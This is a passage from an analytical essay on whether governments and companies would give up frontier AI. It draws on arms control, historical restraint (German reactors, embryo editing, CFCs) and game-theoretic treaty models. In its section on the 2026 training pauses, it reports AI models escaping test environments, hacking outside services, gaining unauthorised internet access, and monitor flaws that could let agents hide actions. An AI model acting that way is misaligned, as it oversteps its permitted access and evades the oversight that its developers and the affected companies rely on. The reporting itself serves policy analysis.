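| Useful life | Thousands of years for plutonium | A few years before better chips replace them |
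| Known smuggling | A few kilograms at most in one seizure | Tens of thousands or more in a year |
| What it makes | One bomb, which nobody can copy | A model that anyone with the file can copy |

Horowitz and Kahn say chips are easier to obtain than bomb material, but in one way they are harder. Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa all made their own fissile material. No country can make the best AI chips alone, because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the chips. Chips also lose value quickly, so a country cut off from new ones falls behind, whereas plutonium lasts for generations.

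Horowitz and Kahn expect this hold to be temporary. Export controls make it more profitable for Chinese companies, which already make less advanced AI chips, to develop substitutes. The controls also cost the exporter money. Nvidia sold about $17 billion of products to China in its 2025 financial year, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let it sell the powerful H200 chip there in return for giving the US government a quarter of the revenue. Governments have never had a comparable reason to sell weapons-grade uranium.

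AI chips are also much easier to smuggle than bomb material. The largest known seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium, in the 1990s, were of about three kilograms, far less than a bomb needs. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If one developer had all 140,000, it could do four training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. But the chips went to many buyers, and a developer that collected enough for one large run would need a building and a power supply that others might notice. Chip controls are therefore better at stopping one very large project than many small ones.

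Controls on physical inputs do the least once a model has been trained. A trained model is a list of numbers called weights, and even a trillion of them take up only one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Klyman and Piliero note that many models just one generation behind the frontier are free to download. Someone who steals weights has the finished product, unlike someone who steals a bomb design and still needs uranium. The thief would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than its developer used to train it, unless they wanted to run thousands of copies. To keep a dangerous model from spreading, governments would have to stop it before training ended, when nobody yet knew exactly what it could do.

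## Have states or firms given up technology that would have paid?

Restraint would probably mean giving up something profitable, because the dangerous and valuable parts of AI are hard to separate. The objection that nobody gives up profitable technology is somewhat weaker if states and firms have done so before.

### Temptations that people resisted

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks such restraint is common. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists technologies that she believes are worth a lot of money but that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, she writes, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that people make real choices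 about technology, and that the economic forces working against those choices are "feebler than commonly thought".

Grace also uses penicillin to argue that those forces are weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial disease killed about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay is better evidence of neglect than of restraint, because nobody was trying to stop penicillin. Once the British and American governments wanted it for wounded soldiers, mass production took only a few years. Companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, so neglect is unlikely to slow it down.

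Grace's examples refute the claim that people never forgo a valuable technology. But she chose them because somebody had held back, so they do not show how often people forgo a profitable one.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies such cases more systematically. A case qualifies if someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but went without it because of harms that would not fall directly on them. Researchers collect possible cases and investigate promising ones, recording how much value people gave up and why. They have investigated three, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists with rough estimates.

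| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering, mainly spraying particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Challenge trials, which deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for covid-19 alone |

The largest estimates come from the weakest cases. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, is mainly unsure who could have collected the money. A covid vaccine that arrived two months sooner would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more, because demand would still have been there two months later. It is also unclear how much time challenge trials would have saved. Researchers first had to find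 a dose of the virus that was safe to give people, and results from healthy young volunteers are weak evidence of how well a vaccine protects older people.

Geoengineering would cost perhaps $1–10 billion a year, a thousandth of its estimated benefit. But the benefit would be spread over the whole world and arrive mostly in later decades. A government could start spraying later and see results within months or years, so governments have lost little by waiting so far. Their position resembles that of states that stopped a nuclear weapons programme but kept the skills to restart it.

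Nuclear power is the strongest of the three cases, because electricity companies and their customers could have kept much of the gain. Korzekwa estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year.

AI Impacts names human genetic engineering and ozone-destroying chemicals as plausible cases of restraint but has not investigated them. These cases and Germany's decision to close its reactors allow a closer test. Four things matter in each: how much the restraint cost, whether people could see the cost at the time, whether rivals also held back, and whether the restraint lasted.

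### Germany's reactors

Nuclear plants produced about a quarter of Germany's electricity before 2011. Opposition to them began in the 1970s and grew after 1986, when fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached much of the country. A government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a plan to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s, but reversed that decision after the accident at Fukushima in Japan on 11 March 2011. An estimated 250,000 Germans protested after the accident. Eight of the 17 reactors closed for good that year, and the last three closed in April 2023.

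Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, estimate that closing nuclear reactors cost Germany €3 to €8 billion a year. They used hourly records from power stations to train a model that predicts how much each station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. More than half of the cost comes from deaths caused by air pollution, so the estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Their 2020 working paper of the same title gave a higher figure, $12 billion.

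The published estimate of what Germany lost by closing its reactors is 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of its GDP at the time. If Acemoglu's low forecast is right, delaying AI by a year would cost a country about 0.1 per cent of its output each year, so Germany has already made a sacrifice of that size. If AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, the delay would cost at least three or four times as much as closing the reactors did. Most of Germany's loss was in health, so its loss of income was smaller than the published estimate.

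The owners' loss was predictable. Reactors are expensive to build but cost only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, and Germany's wholesale electricity price averaged about $42 in 2017. A large reactor could therefore earn its owner about $300 million a year, before fixed costs such as staff. The companies went to court, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them €2.4 billion.

The harm to health was much less obvious, because nobody can identify the people a particular coal plant has killed. Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. But emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary of the research, reports that 81 per cent of Germans supported the policy in 2015, although it had raised electricity prices. The German government therefore gave up a profitable technology without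 believing that the country would be worse off. A government could forgo AI in the same way if its voters were frightened enough, whether or not they judged the danger correctly.

Germany gave up nuclear power without waiting for its neighbours to do the same. Italy had already rejected it, but France kept most of its reactors and sold some of the electricity to Germany. Falling behind a neighbour in AI might leave a country at that neighbour's mercy, whereas having fewer reactors does not.

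The decision has lasted, although Merkel's earlier extension shows that the government could have decided otherwise. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors open only three and a half months longer than planned. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the closure a strategic mistake. By then the owners were dismantling the plants, so reversing the closure would have been very expensive.

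A commenter on the essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that AI will be harder to restrict than nuclear power because its gains come sooner. A company can train and sell an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, whereas a reactor can take a decade to build. That is a good reason to expect more resistance from investors, but Germany's government closed reactors that were already built and earning money.

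### Editing embryos

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly permitted it.

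Grace finds this example especially telling because countries have held back from gene editing without a treaty, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive. It does show that rivals can restrain themselves without a common authority, but the competitive advantage is speculative. Traits such as intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, and nobody knows how to edit them safely. Even if someone did, the country would wait about 20 years for the first edited children to start work.

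The medical gain from editing embryos is clearer but small. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease caused by a single gene can already have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing would mainly help the few who cannot produce such an embryo. Companies can still edit the cells of living patients, whose children do not inherit the changes. In late 2023, Britain and the United States approved the first such treatment, a sickle cell therapy with a US list price of $2.2 million per patient. Regulators can therefore forbid heritable editing while allowing a valuable use of the same technology, but such a separation is much harder for AI.

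The restraint has held since 2018 but is being challenged. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study heritable genome editing, while several scientific and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium. If editing becomes safe enough to attract customers, governments will have more to lose by forbidding it, and their response will be better evidence of whether they would forgo frontier AI than anything they have done so far.

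### Chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were already a profitable product when governments phased them out. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Later amendments required rich countries to stop using CFCs almost completely by 1996, and poorer countries to do so by 2010.

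The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it nearly $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion, so by this estimate restraint would still have brought it a large net gain.

For AI, by contrast, Dasdan expects a state that stops alone to end up worse off. Agreement on CFCs was also easier because scientists could measure the danger. Satellites and ground stations tracked the ozone hole from year to year, whereas AI experts disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe.

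Substitutes made it affordable to give up CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted controls for years, but it was developing replacement gases and could expect to sell them once the law took the cheaper CFCs off the market. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Some electronics companies saved money by cleaning circuit boards with water or not cleaning them at all. People buying refrigerators did not care which gas was used as long as their food stayed cold. Customers of frontier AI, by contrast, are paying for the capability that a limit would take away. Existing models could be a partial substitute, but developers would earn less from them than DuPont could hope to earn from its new gases.

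The Montreal Protocol was designed to get countries to give up CFCs together. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and a fund paid for by richer countries has since spent billions of dollars helping poorer ones switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Countries have mostly complied, with one serious breach. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, began to rise around 2013, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers were using it because it was cheap. Emissions fell again by 2019, after the findings became public and the Chinese government cracked down. Scientists could detect the cheating by sampling the air outside China, but air samples would not reveal a secret AI training run.

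### The AI pauses of 2026

Leading AI companies have also given up some time by pausing training. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also suspected that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response, mainly a pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had also paused some training after its own models broke into outside systems.

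| Measure | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | One reinforcement learning run on a frontier model | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's public release, planned for October | OpenAI released a successor in November |
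| Anthropic's summer pause | Its higher-risk training environments, and hacking tests by outsiders | Several weeks |

None of these was a complete halt. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and safety tests, and kept selling its existing models. When its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the pause, he spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency to advance" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI announced its new flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September, less than a week after the largest run had restarted.

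The second pause began later that month, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training restarted on 1 October without internet access.

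OpenAI said its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the pauses did not visibly reduce its revenue. Both pauses fell in the quarter to September, when its sales rose by nearly half from the previous quarter. That is to be expected when a company keeps selling its current models while it delays the next. The company would lose revenue later, if a rival's better model took its customers. OpenAI's sales did stop growing in October and November, but it had also cut its prices, so there is no way to tell how much the pauses contributed.

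OpenAI chose not to sell a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company held it back because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", among other problems. But less than two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it calls its most capable model for complex professional work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that this is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI postponed the next step rather than giving it up, and released the new model with stricter filters and more monitoring.

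The controls have lasted longer than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. It now requires monitoring for a large share of its research, so it bears a continuing expense to keep developing AI. This resembles the nuclear industry's acceptance of safeguards more than any state's renunciation of the bomb, although OpenAI mostly inspects itself. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed its internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

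The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. A developer whose models break into other companies' computers risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. OpenAI was raising money and Anthropic was preparing to go public, so both needed to reassure investors. AI Impacts looks for cases where the harm would fall on others, and these pauses only partly qualify. They are good evidence that a company will accept a short delay to fix a problem that threatens its own business.

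In 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. A large industry later grew out of that work. Grace counts the moratorium as restraint, and it may have prevented accidents, but the biologists always intended to resume the experiments.

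To give up a technology for good, a company would have to stay stopped while its competitors moved ahead. Anthropic promised something close to this in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which said it would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. It dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

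Anthropic paused some of its training that summer, six months after withdrawing its promise, so a company can hold back for a few weeks without having committed to it. But the new policy dropped the commitment in the situation where keeping it would have cost the most. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under heavy pressure from an ally they depended on, and have gone without the weapons for decades. No government put comparable pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic to stop, and within weeks both were again building more capable systems.

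## Does a higher price rule out an agreement, or require a central authority?

A company or country that stops alone expects its rivals to overtake it, so a lasting halt would need an agreement that competitors also keep. Dasdan treats building AI as a single decision in which each side does best by pressing ahead, but real rivals decide repeatedly and can respond to what the other did last time. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it gives a rough way to estimate how much harder an agreement becomes as the technology grows more tempting.

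### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two states decide every year whether to build more capable AI or hold back. Each state's payoff depends on what both do:

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R = 3 | 0 |
| Build | T = 4 | P = 1 |

If the two sides decided only once, both would build, because building brings 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. But if they decide every year, each can promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and to build every year from then on if the other cheats. A side that cheats then gets 4 (T) for one year and 1 (P) in every later year, instead of 3 (R) every year.

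Whether cheating pays depends on how much a state cares about later years. Let *d* be the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, so that a payoff two years away has a weight of *d*², and so on. Holding back for good is worth R + *d*R + *d*²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

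*d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*

With the payoffs above, *d* must be at least 1/3, so even a rather short-sighted government would keep the agreement. If building alone is worth 10 instead of 4 and nothing else changes, *d* must be at least 7/9, or about 0.78.

The weight *d* combines patience with the chance that the agreement will still exist next year. Suppose a government values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's, and sees a 10 per cent chance that the agreement will collapse for some unrelated reason, such as a change of president. Its *d* is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, which is just high enough for it to keep the agreement when T is 10.

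The state would cheat if detection were slow. If cheating goes unseen for two years, the cheat collects T twice before the punishment begins. Compliance then requires *d*² ≥ 7/9, or a *d* of at least about 0.88.

For most members of the NPT, building a bomb would have been worth no more than going without one, so T was no higher than R. The required *d* was therefore zero or less, and they could hold back without relying on anyone's promise. If frontier AI has a much higher T, states will hold back only if they expect others to do the same and expect to catch any that don't.

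Danger can remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose that building, by one state or both, brings every state an expected loss of 7 a year, perhaps because it carries a 1 per cent annual chance of a catastrophe that each would count as a loss of 700. Building alone is then worth 10 − 7 = 3, no more than a state gets when both hold back. If both build, each gets 1 − 7 = −6. A state that expects its rival to hold back therefore gains nothing by cheating, however little it cares about the future.

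A state that expects its rival to build gets −7 by holding back and −6 by building, so it still builds. Two governments that both understood the danger could therefore keep racing because neither trusted the other to stop. A leader who thought the danger a tenth as large would subtract only 0.7, and the required *d* would fall from 0.78 to 0.70.

Nobody knows the real payoffs, and the United States and China would not have the same ones. The model also assumes that a cheat, once caught, goes back to ordinary rivalry. But a state that reached superintelligence first might win for good, leaving no later years in which to punish it. If one year of cheating has a chance *q* of winning T for ever, the condition becomes

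*d ≥ (T − R) / ((1 − q)(T − P))*

If *T* is 10 and *q* is 10 per cent, *d* must be about 0.86. If *q* is above 22 per cent, *d* would have to exceed 1, so no threat of later punishment could sustain the agreement. This is the most serious difficulty for a treaty on superintelligence, and it depends on how decisive a short lead would be, which experts dispute.

False alarms can also end an agreement. If the parties punish a violation by racing for ever, and have a 10 per cent chance each year of seeing a violation where there was none, the agreement will last only ten years on average.

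### When inspection is itself a danger

Faster detection would help. If states found cheating within six months, a *d* of 0.60 would be enough even with T at 10. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman explain why states so often refuse the inspections that would make this possible.

They formally model the dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe apply to dual-use technology, which is that inspection has to catch cheating without exposing other secrets. In the model, one state might arm in secret, and another offers it concessions not to. If inspection reveals too much, the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to use what it has learned to arm itself. If spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough, the states need no inspectors and the dilemma disappears.

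Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspection reveals nothing except whether a state is complying, an agreement is possible however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect inspection, the other side sees the cheating at once and responds as it would have without an agreement, so the cheat gets no head start. Both sides save the cost of an arms race until one cheats. The same holds in the repeated game, because the required *d* shrinks towards zero as the time before detection does, whatever T is.

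Having to give up more therefore does not by itself rule out an agreement. It makes good inspection more important, and whether states can accept it depends on what else the inspectors would see. The argument assumes that a state that keeps the agreement can still respond as fast as before, but a country whose AI researchers had spent five years in other jobs might not be able to.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and question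 the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened if inspection had been safe for Saddam. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because a government that was already trying to overthrow him might have wanted him gone even if it had proof that he had disarmed.

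Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were almost impossible to hide, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so limiting air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered its shortage of military supplies, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have doubted that Britain could defend it as promised.

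Negotiators can sometimes make inspections acceptable by limiting what they reveal, as they did for the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. A few years later it proposed regular access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. Some cheating might have escaped notice, but both governments decided that the chance of detection was high enough.

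Inspections of AI data centres would raise similar fears. Data centres hold companies' trade secrets and customers' private data, and some do work for armed forces and intelligence agencies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing special-purpose devices in data centres to record evidence of what the chips were doing. A separate data centre that both sides had checked would analyse sensitive information without disclosing it. Inspectors might then learn whether a training run had broken the limit but not what the model was for. According to the report, states could verify rules for AI in data centres this way within a few years if they made a serious effort.

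The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre. Coe and Vaynman list a neutral monitor as one way to make inspection safe, and such a data centre would be a hardware version of one. Each side would still have to believe that the other had not tampered with it. The institute also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the other side's cooperation, which could allow agreements more like the naval treaties.

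### What a costly agreement needs

In the repeated game, the terms of an agreement could make up for a strong temptation to defect. Each row below starts from T = 10, R = 3, P = 1 and detection after one year.

| Change in terms | Effect on the game | Required *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.78 |
| Narrower limits or shared benefits | R rises to 5 | 0.56 |
| Faster detection | Cheating lasts six months | 0.60 |
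| Stronger penalties | P falls to −4 for a cheat | 0.50 |
| All of these | All three effects | 0.13 |

With all the changes, *d* would need to be only 0.39 even if T doubled to 20. The sizes of the changes are invented, but they show that better terms could offset a higher price. However, some of these terms work against each other.

Narrow limits let people keep most of what they value, as Article IV of the NPT let states keep their reactors. But narrow limits on AI are harder to check, because permitted work looks much like forbidden work. Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic option the great powers had in the interwar years, which was to ban all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could easily have spotted violations without having to tell a lorry factory from a tank factory, but the economy would have lost its lorries. A government that bans all large training runs because it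 cannot identify the dangerous ones likewise gives up the harmless ones to make violations easier to spot.

Sharing benefits helps most when the benefits go to countries that give up a lot and fear the danger least. Full compensation is probably too expensive. If AI would add one percentage point to growth, a year's delay would cost countries other than the United States and China roughly $700 billion a year, more than three times what rich countries spend on foreign aid. Compensation also only moves the loss from one member to another. Unless members think they are avoiding a greater danger, there is no overall gain to pay for it.

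A time limit also reduces what members give up, because they postpone the benefits instead of losing them. But in the last year of an agreement, nobody can threaten to stop cooperating next year, so in theory both sides cheat. Expecting that, they have no reason to cooperate the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments are less calculating. Russia, for example, said it would keep to New START's limits even in the treaty's last years. Still, a treaty on AI would probably do better with regular reviews, or with an end that depends on safety tests, than with a fixed date that each side could prepare for.

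Penalties work only if other countries are willing to impose them. Shutting a country out of the chip market would cost the sellers billions, and American sanctions on India and Pakistan were short-lived. A penalty that does little harm to the country imposing it is more credible than a harsher one that hurts both sides.

### Chips as reward and penalty

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposes using access to chips to hold an agreement together. The United States and its allies would commit to regulating their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems (especially with poorer members), and stopping countries outside the agreement from developing dangerous systems. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and advanced software.

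Countries would give up little by joining, since O'Keefe wants to restrict only systems that tests show to be dangerous, and developers could still sell many of those with safeguards. He suggests several ways to share the benefits, including cheaper use of frontier models, computing capacity and cash. He warns that a country might accept chips or model weights, leave the agreement and keep them. Suppliers can avoid this by providing access over the internet, which they can withdraw.

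The penalty depends on controlling supply. O'Keefe says the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. He concedes that China is trying to build its own supply chain, and leaves open whether China should be a member. He also thinks the plan works best while private companies do most of the development, because governments may be less strict with their own projects. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* doubts that private companies will keep leading development, arguing that a government that believed in superintelligence would take over the companies building it.

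American policy has since moved away from O'Keefe's plan. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups for access to advanced chips, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect, and in December agreed to sell China more powerful chips. These decisions make it harder to believe that the United States would give up sales for long to punish a country that broke the rules.

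### A supervised slowdown

The agreement in *AI 2040* is more ambitious because it includes China from the start. In the scenario, both countries declare where their AI chips are and pause all training while existing models keep serving customers. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Companies publish how they train their models so rivals can see anything dangerous and less advanced companies can catch up. They keep the weights of their best models private because a secret project could use them.

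Kokotajlo expects checking compliance to be cheap. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his views, about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. He thinks a secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind the public ones, in which case cheating would bring little gain.

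In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes the scenario's plan for new data centres, which includes an unusual penalty. China builds its new data centres in Canada, within easy reach of American forces, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, next to China. If the agreement collapses, each country moves to seize the other's data centres, and the owners destroy their chips so that the rival cannot have them. This "mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to prevent either side from starting a new race with the computing power it gained during the agreement.

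*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan would leave the United States and China at each other's mercy, with no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, American regulators want to ban a promising Chinese training method, and the two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until China gives way. The critic argues that governments usually sign agreements to avoid settling matters this way, and would be reluctant to let a growing part of their economy depend on such disputes.

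The critic also thinks China might not want the agreement. When the critique appeared, China was perhaps eight months behind in AI but led in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else, so its leaders might not believe they were about to lose everything. One of the scenario's authors conceded that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to, because the side that is falling behind gains more from a slowdown.

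The strongest criticism concerns the threat of destruction. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and both superpowers built radar to detect one, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagreed about it. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might even start the destruction on purpose. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that exposed data centres would tempt a rival to seize or sabotage them, or to destroy them quickly after a false alarm. A country can safely delay its response if its nuclear missiles are on submarines that can survive a first strike, but not if its data centres are near an enemy's border.

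The scenario's author replied that research transparency and the threat of destruction, however loosely organised, would still be better than the current race. That may be right, but the critics are asking whether two wary governments would sign. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like their plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

### A long halt

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would hold AI back for much longer, possibly decades. The United States and China would lead it. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about what 320 H100 chips can do in three months, and require anyone with more than 16 such chips in one cluster to keep them at a monitored site. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, so that developers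 could not train steadily more capable models within the limit. People could keep using today's models. Members could respond to a dangerous violation with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

This draft would require far greater sacrifices than O'Keefe's plan. MIRI admits that it would give up useful systems and the American lead, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. In return, inspectors would not have to decide which large training runs were dangerous. But 16 chips fit in one cabinet, and watching researchers is more intrusive than counting machines. Only a government that took the danger very seriously would accept these terms.

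The AI Futures Project has considered a similar halt, which it calls Plan S, and thinks the choice depends on how long an agreement would last. According to hardlyworking1's summary, it fears that a complete halt would collapse within a decade or so and the race would resume, perhaps between more hostile governments. Its own plan uses the time to build better AI that can help with safety research. Someone who expects a treaty to last, or thinks better AI would bring more danger than help, should prefer the halt.

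| Proposal | What it would stop | Reward for taking part | Penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips for Peace* | Frontier systems that fail safety standards | Chips and a share of the benefits | Expulsion and loss of chips |
| *AI 2040* | Rapid or secret progress, and superintelligence until 2040 | Open research and continued growth | Loss of computing power |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and some research | Current AI and less danger | Sanctions, up to military force |
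| US–China dialogue | Nothing so far | Warnings and testing methods | None |

### What governments and companies have offered

At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China that was due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

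On 10 November, before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said the two countries would keep competing. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

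None of this limits what either country may build. An incident channel could still be useful later by helping each government tell an accident from a violation, which would reduce the risk of ending an agreement by mistake. Rivalry does not rule out going further. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while signing arms control agreements. War on the Rocks likewise finds that states have managed to limit weapons in tense times as well as calmer ones.

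Amodei's position has changed over 2026. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argues that AI is moving much faster than political institutions. The Decoder describes its approach to cooperation as mainly an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. This resembles O'Keefe's plan without the open question about China. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and then global cooperation.

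Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could detect a broken promise quickly, but neither company has promised to stay below any particular level of capability. Coordination on speed would go further, but it would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The companies have begun with the step that requires them to give up the least, as one would expect if each thinks its rivals might not follow.

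### Does AI need a sovereign?

A Hobbesian would find support for a central authority in the repeated game. When T is 10, a government with a *d* of 0.7 will cheat despite appeals to its long-term interest. An authority could remove the gain by imposing a penalty of 7 on every cheat, or 14 if it caught only half of them. A greater temptation requires a larger penalty, and separate states may each leave it to others to impose. When cheating once could bring permanent victory, punishment comes too late, so somebody must be able to stop the project before it is finished. Sætra's case for a world government is stronger for such a technology than for one that most states never wanted.

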